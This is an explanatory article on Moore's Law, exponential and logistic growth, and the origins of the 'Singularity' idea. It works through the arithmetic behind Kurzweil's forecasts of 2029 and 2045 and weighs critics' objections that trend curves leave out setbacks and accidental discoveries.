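# Moore's Law, the Singularity, and the objection that trend forecasts leave out setbacks and accidental discoveries

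## What Moore's Law and the Singularity are

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a physical chemist who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, first described the trend in a 1965 magazine article. The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, moves beyond human control or prediction. The two ideas often appear together because some of the best-known forecasts of a Singularity project the steady improvement of computer hardware several decades ahead, then predict similar improvement in biology and intelligence.

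### Moore's two statements

A chip, or integrated circuit, carries many electronic components, such as transistors, resistors and diodes, on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore, who ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, considered how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect ruins the chip, so the manufacturer throws more chips away. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number, which was about 50 in 1965. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and, since it had been rising by "roughly a factor of two per year", 65,000 by 1975.

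According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason for it to change much within ten years.

The forecast turned out to be quite accurate, and in a 1975 talk, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore analyzed what had produced the growth. Annual doubling implied a rise of about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", by which he meant that engineers had learned to waste less of the chip's surface. This source was running out because engineers could not use more than the whole surface, and he expected only one more factor of four from it. He therefore expected the pace to slow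 to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

The two-year figure became standard. Many popular accounts give eighteen months, a figure that comes from David House, an Intel executive, and referred to chip performance rather than the number of transistors.

Moore had also changed what he counted. His 1965 graph showed chips with the lowest cost per component, while his 1975 graph showed the most complex chips of each year. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, concludes that there have been several Moore's Laws, each replacing the last as the industry changed, and that this succession makes the law look more accurate than any one version was. He also describes the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies set their production goals by it and confirmed it by meeting them.

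Moore's Law differs from a physical law such as gravity because transistor counts double only if somebody pays for the engineering. Moore acknowledged this in 1965. He saw no physical barrier to making chips without defects and thought the work required no new fundamental research, only effort, which manufacturers would supply as long as it was profitable.

### Exponential growth and the S-curve

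A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, it reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T) after t years. With a two-year doubling, twenty years contain ten doublings, which multiply the starting number by 2^10, or 1,024. Small changes in T make a large difference. At Moore's original one-year doubling, the same twenty years give a factor of 2^20, or 1,048,576, so his 1975 revision to two years cut a twenty-year projection about a thousandfold.

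On an ordinary chart, a steadily doubling quantity stays near the bottom for a long time and then rises steeply. Forecasters usually prefer a logarithmic chart, on which each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by ten. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log N = log N₀ + (t/T) × log 2, which is a straight line whose slope depends only on the doubling time, so it is easy to extend with a ruler. A logarithmic chart also makes forecasting errors look small. If the vertical axis covers twelve powers of ten, a machine with half the expected computing power sits below the line by only a fortieth of the chart's height.

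The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the most prominent forecaster of a Singularity, illustrates exponential growth in *The Six Epochs* (2005) with lily pads that double every few days on a lake. Their owner sees that they cover less than 1 percent of the water, goes on holiday, and returns a few weeks later to find the lake full, because seven doublings are a 128-fold increase. Kurzweil uses the story to show that people who expect steady growth are surprised by exponential growth, though the doubling also has to stop once the pads cover the lake.

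Growth that looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, follows an S-curve. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, set out the standard example, the logistic curve. Its rate of growth is

k × y × (1 − y/L),

where y is the quantity, k its initial growth rate and L the ceiling. The bracket works as a brake. When y is 1 percent of the ceiling, the bracket equals 0.99 and the quantity grows almost exactly as a pure exponential would. At half the ceiling the bracket has fallen to 0.5. This is the inflection point, after which each year adds less than the year before.

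The difference between growth with a ceiling and growth without one appears late. For example, three quantities could all start at 1 and at first double every two years. One has no ceiling, one has a ceiling of a million, and one has a ceiling of ten thousand.

| Years elapsed | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 31.9 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 929 |
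| 30 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 7,662 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 511,856 | 9,906 |

With any ordinary measurement error, an observer in year 10 could not tell these curves apart. By year 40 the largest is more than a hundred times the smallest. Sandberg and colleagues note that early data reveal a lot about the growth rate but almost nothing about the ceiling. They also construct S-curves that stay purely exponential until halfway up, for which even unlimited perfect early measurements would leave the ceiling unknown.

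This is a problem for both believers and doubters. A straight line on a logarithmic chart doesn't show that a trend has no ceiling or that the ceiling is far away. But Sandberg and colleagues find that people who fit an S-curve to a trend that is still rising typically place the bend too close to the present. Their main example is oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production kept increasing.

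### Where the word "Singularity" comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value, such as 1/x when x is zero. Exponential growth, such as Moore's Law, never reaches one, because the curve has a finite height at every date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that a singularity requires a faster kind of growth. The usual example is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years, and the curve turns vertical. Even where a model does contain a singularity, Ord is not sure that anybody in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite; the model stops fitting at some earlier date.

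Writers on technology have used "singularity" more loosely, and the idea is older than the word. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the idea to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams started from the doubling of coal output, and by 1909 he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

*John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend the mathematician, introduced the word "singularity" to this subject. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating pace of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Later writers, including Kurzweil, print this as von Neumann's own statement, but it is Ulam's summary of their conversation, and it does not mention intelligent machines.

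In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a machine better than itself, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He called the rapid growth in machine intelligence that would follow an "intelligence explosion".

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, applied the word to intelligent machines. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and wrote about it in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The article is the earliest example of this sense in the *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. He compared the singularity to the centre of a black hole because he thought we could not see past the arrival of minds greater than ours. In *The Coming Technological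 Singularity*, Vinge (1993) held that the Singularity required superhuman intelligence, whereas von Neumann seemed to him to be thinking of ordinary progress. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he based this "largely" on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also described a future in which he was wrong, where designers failed to manage the complexity of their chips, hardware improvement levelled off in the early 2000s, and people owned very powerful machines that never became superhumanly intelligent.

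In 2005, Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast that human life is "irreversibly transformed". He added that growth rates would remain finite, though growth would be so steep that it looked vertical. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calls the word a metaphor, still predicts the Singularity for around 2045, and says it means people merging with AI by connecting their brains to computers. He expects these enhanced humans to keep up with the change, whereas Vinge expected the human era to end.

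A superhuman machine could arrive without humans merging with machines, which would meet Vinge's definition of the Singularity but not Kurzweil's. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that the Singularity was under way, he described one continuing exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is much closer to Kurzweil's steep curve than to Vinge's black hole.

### Transistors, price-performance and intelligence

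Arguments about the Singularity often conflate different quantities. Moore's Law concerns the number of transistors on a chip. Price-performance, which matters more to someone buying a computer, is the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. Kurzweil's central chart plots price-performance from 1939 to 2023, in computations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar, so it includes machines built before the chip was invented. He treats Moore's Law as one instance of a wider pattern, which he calls the "law of accelerating returns".

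Transistor counts and price-performance can grow at different rates. Kurzweil estimates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computation when he wrote his 2024 book as it had in 2005. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in about 18 years, or one about every 16 months. Doubling every two years would have given nine doublings, a factor of 512. Cheaper manufacturing, or a chip designed for one kind of task, can raise price-performance without adding transistors. Continued growth in price-performance therefore doesn't prove that Moore's Law still holds, since Kurzweil's curve can continue even if Moore's Law slows.

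Machine intelligence is even harder to measure, because it has no agreed unit. Ord points out that several recent models of self-improving AI track computational efficiency instead, which avoids this problem but means they are not models of intelligence. To predict a date for superhuman machines from a hardware trend, a forecaster must also estimate how much computation intelligence takes. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructs the 2045 date this way, as an extrapolation of hardware combined with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society.

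Forecasts of when computers will match the human brain can depend more on the estimate of the brain's computing power than on the hardware trend. Vinge reports that at a 1992 workshop, some participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Others thought that brain cells might do far more than most people believed, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. At the same rate of one doubling every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in about 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in about 66. Closing the gap would provide only the raw computing power, and Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software after that.

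Kurzweil and those who reason like him hold that progress in computing has been regular for long enough to project forward, across changes of technology and into biology and intelligence. Their critics reply that such a curve is based on what went well. They argue that it leaves out setbacks, such as the controversies that held up stem-cell research, and cannot account for accidental discoveries, because nobody can predict when they will happen.

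## The case for extrapolating

Kurzweil argues that people expect steady growth, the mistake in his lily-pad story, because an exponential curve looks almost straight over a few years. In a 2005 talk, *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology*, he described a brain researcher who needed 18 months to model one ion channel, a tiny gate in the wall of a nerve cell. The researcher added up the remaining channels and other details and concluded that reverse-engineering the brain would take a century. Kurzweil objected that this estimate assumed the work would never speed up.

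Ray Kurzweil set out his reasons for expecting technological progress to accelerate in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and expanded them in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) makes much the same argument with some different numbers.

### Forty-nine machines and five paradigms

For the 2001 essay, Kurzweil compared 49 calculators and computers, beginning with the electromechanical machines that processed the 1890 US census. He worked out how many calculations per second each delivered for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, and plotted the results on a logarithmic chart, where they formed a line that bent upward. Price-performance had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2000 it was doubling about once a year.

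Moore's Law covers only the last part of this chart. Electromechanical calculators came first, followed by relay machines, vacuum-tube computers, computers with separate transistors and then integrated circuits. Kurzweil calls each of these five ways of computing a paradigm. He prefers price-performance to transistor counts partly because it also reflects improvements in computer design, such as letting one machine work on several instructions at once.

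Each paradigm follows an S-curve. *Kurzweil's Law* (2004) argues that near the top of the curve, as the old method gets harder to improve, research money moves to possible replacements, and usually one of them already works in some small market. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum. By then, around 1960, transistors had a strong market in portable radios. The replacement begins a new S-curve, and the successive curves add up to continued exponential growth.

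If each paradigm improves price-performance a thousandfold before it flattens, five in a row improve it by a factor of 10^15. This is close to the range of Kurzweil's fitted curve, which rises from 10^-5 calculations per second for $1,000 in 1900, or roughly one calculation a day, to about 2.5 billion per second in 2000. The combined curve stays smooth only if each new paradigm is ready when the old one runs out. If one arrived 15 years late, the curve would be flat for 15 years and would reach every later level about 15 years behind schedule.

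Kurzweil therefore expects Moore's Law to end. In 2001 he thought transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest, and he named three-dimensional circuits as the sixth paradigm. Critics often compare exponential trends to rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run out of food. The physicist Theodore Modis argues that the whole series of paradigms may be the early part of one larger S-curve. Kurzweil agrees that there is a ceiling but thinks it is very far away. In the 2005 book's replies to critics, which Alan's *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reprints at length, he estimates that one kilogram of matter could in principle perform 10^42 calculations per second, about 10^16 times his figure for all human brains together.

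### Why the growth should continue

Extrapolating from past machines requires a reason to expect the next one to follow the same trend. Kurzweil's reason is the law of accelerating returns, which holds that engineers use each generation of technology to build the next. They designed the first computers on paper and wired them by hand, whereas later designers used computers to work out most of the detail.

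The 2001 essay turns this into a small model. Let V be price-performance and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that

V = c₁ × W and dW/dt = c₂ × V,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Better knowledge gives proportionally better computers, and better computers add to knowledge proportionally faster. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂ × W, and a quantity that grows in proportion to itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil then brings in N, the amount that people spend on computation, which has also grown exponentially. The second equation becomes dW/dt = c₂ × N × V. The growth rate now rises with N, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. He calls this a "double exponential" and uses it to explain the upward bend in his chart.

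The model's exponential growth depends on the assumption that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, V. If discoveries became harder to make, so that this rate rose only with the square root of V, the simpler model would give growth with the square of time, which eventually falls far behind any exponential. Kurzweil calls the first equation conservative, because separate innovations multiply one another's effects, but he gives little support for the second beyond the example of design tools. The model also has no term for setbacks, so a war or a ban could enter it only through a change in N or one of the constants.

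He thinks the same feedback operates throughout evolution, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, with each major step taking less time than the one before. When people accused him of choosing events that fitted his line, he replotted the chart using key events listed by 14 other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The points were more spread out but still showed acceleration. This chart depends on what historians consider a key event, so it is much weaker evidence than a count of calculations per dollar.

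### From computers to genes and brains

Kurzweil extends the law to biology because he sees biology as information processing too. His best example is DNA sequencing. By his account, researchers in 1989 had sequenced one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and critics expected the fifteen-year Human Genome Project to take centuries. Ten years into the project, only 2 percent was complete. But the amount of sequenced DNA was doubling every year, and going from 2 percent to 100 percent takes fewer than six doublings, so the project finished on time.

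The cost of sequencing DNA also fell, by Kurzweil's figures, from $10 per base pair (a single "letter" of DNA) in 1990 to 2 cents in 2004. That is a 500-fold drop, or about nine halvings in 14 years, one every 19 months. This is fast, but slower than the yearly doubling of price-performance that he claims for every information technology.

Reading genes cheaply is only one part of curing a disease. In the same talk, Kurzweil expected medicine to overcome cancer, heart disease and diabetes within about 15 years. Sequencing has become far cheaper since then, but those diseases are still major causes of death.

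Kurzweil accepts that a computer as powerful as the brain would not be intelligent without the right software, and he expected engineers to find much of that software by scanning and copying the brain. In 2005 he reported that the spatial resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, and he expected detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions by the 2020s.

To show that the task was manageable, Kurzweil estimated how much information the brain's design could contain. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, or 30 to 100 million after compression, and also has to specify the rest of the body. The trillions of connections in an adult brain contain far more information. Kurzweil explains the difference by saying that genes give fairly simple wiring rules, which the growing brain repeats with random variation and then adjusts through experience. If he is right, engineers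 need to recover the rules and the learning process, and can leave the individual connections to training.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil mentioned another route, in which engineers would train large neural networks and have them read the world's literature. This is much closer than brain scanning to how developers build today's language models. His dates for machine intelligence therefore don't depend entirely on the brain-scanning trend, even though he called copying the brain the "most compelling" route.

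### From price-performance to a date

In 2001, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. By 2005 he was using the rounder figure of 10^16.

If the doubling time stays fixed, the date at which $1,000 buys that much computation is

starting year + T × log₂(B/P),

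where B is the brain's computing power, P is what $1,000 bought in the starting year, and T is the doubling time in years. Kurzweil's fitted curve gives 2.5 × 10^9 calculations per second for P in 2000. With B at 10^16, the ratio B/P is about 4 million, or 22 doublings. At one doubling a year, $1,000 of hardware matches a brain in 2022. Kurzweil's own curve, with its shrinking doubling time, reaches his slightly higher 2001 estimate around 2023.

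Other choices give quite different dates:

| Brain estimate (calculations per second) | Doubling every year | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2015 | 2023 | 2031 |
| 10^16 | 2022 | 2033 | 2044 |
| 10^18 | 2029 | 2043 | 2057 |

A hundredfold change in the brain estimate equals 6.6 doublings, so it moves the date by about seven years if price-performance doubles every year and by about 13 if it doubles every two years. Kurzweil is therefore right that even a large error in the brain estimate moves the date relatively little, provided that the doubling time is short. The doubling time matters more, since lengthening it from one year to two delays the date by 22 years when the brain estimate is 10^16.

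The starting figure can also include a factor of 100 that readers may not notice. Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onward assume that computers will use neural-network calculations, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He estimated that this assumption made his forecast dates about six years earlier.

*Halfway to the Singularity* compares Kurzweil's projection for 2023, about 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000, with his own later data and finds that the hardware fell short by a factor of 100. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10^16 to 10^14 calculations per second. The two changes roughly cancel, so $1,000 of hardware still matches a brain at about the time he originally predicted. There may be good reasons for the lower estimate, but the agreement on the date is weaker evidence for his method than it looks.

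In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy hardware with a brain's computing power by 2020, and he allowed most of another decade for the software. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

The 2045 date for the Singularity needs several more assumptions. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of the 2005 book, $1,000 buys about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computation. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year's spending buys 10^26 calculations per second, equal to ten billion human brains at 10^16 each.

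Kurzweil does not place the Singularity there. In an interview with ACM Ubiquity, he expected machine intelligence to be billions of times more powerful than human intelligence by the 2040s, and he regarded a change on that scale as the profound transformation. For the same trillion dollars to buy a billion times humanity's computing power, $1,000 would have to buy 10^26 calculations per second, as much as the human race performs. The 2001 essay put that point around 2049, close to the later date of 2045. However, the choice of a billionfold lead doesn't follow from the arithmetic. A thousandfold lead would need 20 fewer doublings and arrive many years earlier.

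The later date is also far more sensitive to the doubling time. Going from one brain for $1,000 to ten billion brains takes another 33 doublings. Kurzweil's 2001 curve fits them into 26 years, an average doubling time of about nine months. If we start again from the 2000 figure, with the brain at 10^16, and hold the doubling time constant, $1,000 buys as much computation as all human brains in 2055 with a doubling time of one year, in 2083 with 18 months, and in 2110 with two years.

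So far the doubling time has not shrunk as much as the curve requires. At the 16-month doubling time of 2005 to 2023, the date would fall in the 2070s. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of the 2024 book, gives a 20-quadrillion-fold gain over 80 years. That is about 54 doublings, or one every 18 months, so the recent pace is only slightly faster than the long-run average. Kurzweil has another reason to expect faster growth, since he thinks machine-learning systems will soon start to improve themselves. But this would be a new cause of growth, and a chart of past hardware can't show how strong it will be.

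Kurzweil conceded to the journalist David Kushner, in an interview for *When Humans & Machines Merge*, that the Singularity might take "a few years longer". That margin is reasonable if the brain estimate is wrong, but much too small if the doubling time is wrong.

### Molecules in a gas

Research progresses less smoothly than these calculations imply. Companies go bankrupt, promising methods fail, and some of the most useful discoveries are accidents. Kurzweil accepts that this is true of individual projects. In a panel discussion published in Partisan Review (2000), he said he hated writing scenarios about someone's morning in 2035 because the details would always be wrong and nobody could anticipate the inventions still to come.

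Kurzweil replies that an overall trend can be regular even when the events behind it are not. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule in a gas, but physicists can predict the pressure of the whole gas very precisely. Kurzweil said in 2005 that he couldn't tell which wireless standard would win or whether Google's shares would be higher in three years, but he thought he could predict the cost of computing in 2010 and of sequencing a base pair of DNA in 2012. The same reasoning applies to accidental discoveries. If thousands of laboratories are at work, a forecaster might know roughly how often they will find something unexpected without knowing what or where.

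Kurzweil's historical evidence is that the curve continued through wars and economic crises. He finds a three-year doubling time from 1910 to 1950, a period that includes both world wars and the Great Depression. In a later talk, included in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of updates on his work, he says that growth since 1939 has continued "regardless of whether there is war or peace". The evidence is fairly coarse, because forty-nine machines over a century average about one every two years, and a pause of two or three years would be hard to see. War also stimulated some of this progress, since governments paid for several of the early machines to break codes and calculate the paths of shells.

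The gas comparison works because independent variations average out. If the results of independent projects each vary by 50 percent, the average of N projects varies by 50/√N percent, which is 5 percent for 100 projects and half a percent for 10,000. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, so the variation in their average is far too small to notice.

Averaging removes much less of the variation when the same events affect every project. If the correlation between any two projects is only 0.1, their average still varies by about 16 percent no matter how many there are, because a recession or the failure of a shared supplier hits all of them at once. The comparison therefore holds only if computing has many separate efforts that don't depend on the same few factories, customers or lenders.

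The shocks that remain must also be small relative to the trend, and fast growth greatly helps Kurzweil's case on this point. If price-performance doubles every year, an event that permanently destroys nine tenths of it delays all later milestones by only 3.3 years. A five-year halt delays them by five years. In a field that improves by 2 percent a year, recovering from the same loss would take more than a century. Several serious setbacks could therefore hit computing without moving a date such as 2045 very far. A change in the growth rate is more damaging. If a crisis permanently lengthened the doubling time from one year to two, a milestone that had been 20 years away would be 40 years away.

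Extrapolation also requires a quantity that averages over many separate efforts. Price-performance qualifies because it combines the work of many engineers, so a gain in one area can offset a shortfall in another. The software for human-level intelligence might instead depend on a few discoveries. Predicting its arrival would then be more like predicting the path of one molecule than the pressure of a gas. Kurzweil answers that thousands of small steps, each an ordinary improvement on some company's last product, will be enough.

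### Stones in a stream

Bans and ethical disputes differ from recessions because they can single out one line of research and obstruct it for years. In *The Singularity*, a talk on the science website Edge, Kurzweil asked whether war or disputes such as the one over stem cells might stop exponential progress, and said he strongly believed they would not. He compared the debates to "stones in a stream", with the water running around them, and said, "You haven't seen any of these biological technologies held up for one week".

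This is the original source of a remark that people often quote without its context, but its date is uncertain. Alan gives January 2020, which is far too late. The Edge page gives 24 March 2001, but Edge's 2002 archive lists a Kurzweil talk titled "The Intelligent Universe" under 25 March 2002, and lists a talk with the same title and summary again in November. The March entry probably has the wrong title and refers to *The Singularity*.

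In the talk, Kurzweil gives his age as 53, which was true from February 2001 to February 2002. This fits the printed date, but it also fits publication in March 2002 if Edge recorded the talk a few weeks earlier. His concern that terrorists might engineer a pathogen suggests that he spoke in the months after the attacks of September 2001. Partisan Review (2002) also printed a discussion of stem cells in which he used the same image of stones in a stream. March 2002 is therefore the more likely publication date, though the evidence isn't conclusive.

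The meaning of Kurzweil's remark depends on the year he made it. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells, which come from early embryos and can become any tissue of the body. In March 2001, Kurzweil would have been talking about the controversy before it led to this policy, but a year later he would have been claiming that the policy had caused no delay.

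His reason was that scientists would find substitutes. He predicted in the Edge talk that they would learn to turn skin cells into other kinds of cell without using a fertilized egg, which would avoid the ethical problem. In Partisan Review he went further and said the controversy had accelerated this work. He also thought this method was more practical, because egg cells are scarce.

By 2005 Kurzweil had more examples and had made the claim more cautious. In the book's reply to critics, in Alan's extract, he calls the American restrictions "unfortunate" and says it is hard to argue that they had affected cell-therapy research "to a significant degree". He cites progress in converting one cell type into another, a new research center at Harvard, and California's decision to raise $3 billion for stem-cell research. He adds that regulation had had no measurable effect on any of the trends in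 the book, and that only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop them.

The version from the Edge talk is easy to test, because one laboratory that had to stop work for a month would refute it. The 2005 version concerns a whole field, so testing it requires an estimate of how fast the field would have moved without the restrictions. It is also compatible with serious losses, because biotechnology as a whole could advance on schedule while patients waited years longer for a particular treatment.

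The stream comparison holds only if researchers can turn elsewhere when their work is restricted. A restriction in one country does less harm if other countries, states or private donors will pay for the work. Kurzweil expects that somebody usually will, because companies that refuse to develop a profitable technology lose out to competitors that develop it, and because the public wants cures. A worldwide restriction, or one on a technology that only a few organizations can afford to develop, would leave researchers fewer alternatives.

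The substitute must also be reasonably quick to develop and must not depend on the blocked research. If scientists had to study embryonic stem cells to learn how to reprogram skin cells, limits on the embryonic work would slow the alternative too.

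## The objection that the curve counts only what favours progress

Four years after *The Singularity Is Near* appeared, the science blogger Greg Fish argued against Kurzweil in *Ray Kurzweil's Exponential Mythology* (World of Weird Things, 2009). He described innovation as a messy process that depends on new discoveries, money, politics and nature. In his view, this was why decades of stem-cell research were still far from producing cures for cancer or spare organs, and why nobody had returned to the Moon, though books in the 1980s had forecast flights to Alpha Centauri.

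Fish complained about slow science as well as politics, and he did not single out the American limits on federal funding. The way around those limits that Kurzweil predicted would therefore answer only part of his complaint.

A year earlier, Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt Technical University, had objected to the way forecasters use Moore's Law in *Singular Simplicity* (2008). He agreed that the law had described chips remarkably well, but he thought believers in the Singularity were wrong to apply the same curve to nanotechnology, biology and the study of the mind. They assume first that the trend in chips will continue, and then that other fields will follow it, which he called extrapolating an extrapolation.

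Fish and Nordmann make several claims at once, and each could be true without the others. Different evidence would settle each one.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters picked the data points to fit the curve | The acceleration disappears when somebody else picks the points by a rule chosen in advance | Data from after the forecast continue the line |
| The curve leaves out setbacks | Fields that stalled are missing, or stalls are becoming more common | A complete record of the same quantity, including the stalls, gives the same line |
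| The curve leaves out accidental discoveries | Progress depended on a few finds that came at irregular times | Finds are so numerous that they arrive at a fairly steady rate |
| The trend in chips does not carry over to other fields | Results in another field, such as new treatments, improve slowly even though computing gets cheaper | Those results improve about as fast as chips do |

### Who chose the points

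Fish mainly criticizes Kurzweil's chart of milestones in evolution and technology. He asks why it includes stone tools and the wheel but no aircraft or nuclear weapons, and the personal computer but no spaceflight. It also leaves out mass extinctions and a steam engine that ancient people built but then ignored because labor was cheap.

Some of these omissions don't help his case. Aircraft, nuclear weapons and spaceflight all belong to the twentieth century, so adding them would put recent milestones closer together and make the acceleration look stronger. The dead ends support him better, because a chart of successes can't show how often people fail.

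Kurzweil answered the charge of selection by using other people's lists of key events. Much of that data came from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, one of his main critics. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) openly acknowledges the data's weaknesses. Only 12 of his 15 timelines were independent. One consisted of his own guesses, he added the dates to another himself, and some of the data came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted for a class. He pooled 302 events and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet.

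The dates of these milestones follow a regular pattern. Up to the middle of the twentieth century, each one is on average a little more than twice as close to the year 2000 as the one before. The later ones, starting with the wheel and writing, date from roughly 4,900, 2,400, 1,400, 540, 220, 100 and 50 years before 2000.

Real acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would fading memory. Suppose that important events happen at a constant rate, and that historians list c/t of them per year at a distance of t years, where c is a constant. The number they list between t₁ and t₂ years ago is then

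c × ln(t₂/t₁),

which depends only on the ratio between the two dates. They would list as many milestones between 100 and 200 years ago as between one and two billion years ago. Modis raises this possibility himself, after someone told him that Facebook was as important as the internet. He points out that the crowding would then appear from any date, including the 1950s, when von Neumann noticed it.

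Historians could test this by making the same kind of chart from encyclopedias printed in 1900. If those milestones clustered near 1900, a bias toward recent events would explain much of the acceleration. Without such a test, the milestone chart is very weak evidence for a Singularity.

The price-performance chart is harder to dismiss, because calculations per dollar don't depend on what a historian finds important. Kurzweil could still have chosen favorable trends. A LessWrong article, *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, complains that his 2005 book plots memory prices, processor clock speeds, hard drives and internet hosts but doesn't mention technologies that broke the pattern. Data from after 2005 are a fairer test because he could not have selected them, and the results are mixed. Price-performance kept growing exponentially, but in 2023 it was a hundred times lower than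 he had projected. Clock speeds stopped rising steeply at about the time the book came out.

Even the data behind Moore's Law are open to this objection. Ilkka Tuomi, a researcher on the information society, argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that the law "never was valid". He thought it had survived because people kept changing its meaning, from component counts to processor power to computing per dollar, and chose evidence to suit the latest version.

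Tuomi's most detailed example is Moore's 1975 talk, in which the newest data point was a memory chip with 16,384 bits. Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components, then calculated as if it had 64,000, which almost matched his forecast of 65,000. Tuomi admits it is unclear which chip was the most complex that year, but Intel did not introduce a 64-kilobit device until 1979.

If the true figure was about 32,000, the number of components had doubled 15 times, not 16, in the 16 years since 1959. This raises the doubling time only from 12 months to 12.8, so the trend still holds. It weakens Moore's explanation more, because the factor he credited to "cleverness" falls from 100 to about 50.

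Tuomi adds in the conclusion that later accounts removed some of the kinks from the history. In a 2003 reply, Kurzweil argued that growth was exponential even if people disagreed about the doubling time. This is a good defense of the curve's general shape but not of the 2045 date, which moves by decades when the doubling time changes.

### Setbacks and lucky finds

Critics who say that the curve leaves out setbacks may mean either that the chart does not label them or that the data does not reflect them. Kurzweil's price-performance chart plots machines that people built and what those machines cost. If a war or a failed design slowed progress, the later points are lower as a result. The average growth rate therefore includes the effects of past setbacks and past luck, and labeling them would not change the line. But the chart covers only computers, so it does leave out setbacks in other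 fields, such as fusion reactors and stem-cell treatments.

Kurzweil accepts part of the criticism. In his 2001 essay he says people overestimate what they can achieve in the short term because they "leave out necessary details".

Accidental discoveries affect a forecast differently from setbacks. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves wrote that "unpredictable flashes of insight" interrupt the slow work of building and testing theories. A summary by AI Impacts, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, gives three examples from brain science, including the discovery of long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connections between nerve cells. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict future knowledge. Allen and Greaves need only the weaker claim that important insights come at irregular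 times.

A setback such as a ban delays a technology, while an accidental discovery can bring it forward, though critics often mention the two together as if both made a Singularity less likely. Suppose a forecaster expects a treatment in 20 years, with an even chance of a setback that delays it by five years and, independently, an even chance of a discovery that brings it forward by five. The probability that the treatment arrives after 15 years is then one quarter, after 20 years one half, and after 25 years one quarter. The average is still 20 years, but the forecast is less certain. To argue for a later date, critics must show that future setbacks will outweigh future accidental discoveries by more than they did in the data behind the trend.

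Uncertainty can also shift the average wait, depending on how the parts of a project fit together. For example, three developments might each be equally likely to take 15, 20 or 25 years. A technology that needs all three would take 23.3 years on average, because it depends on the slowest, while one that needs any one of them would take 16.7 years. Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain needs good scans, accurate models and fast computers, so a delay in any of them delays the whole plan. Machine intelligence in general may have several possible routes, in which case an unexpected success on one could make it arrive early.

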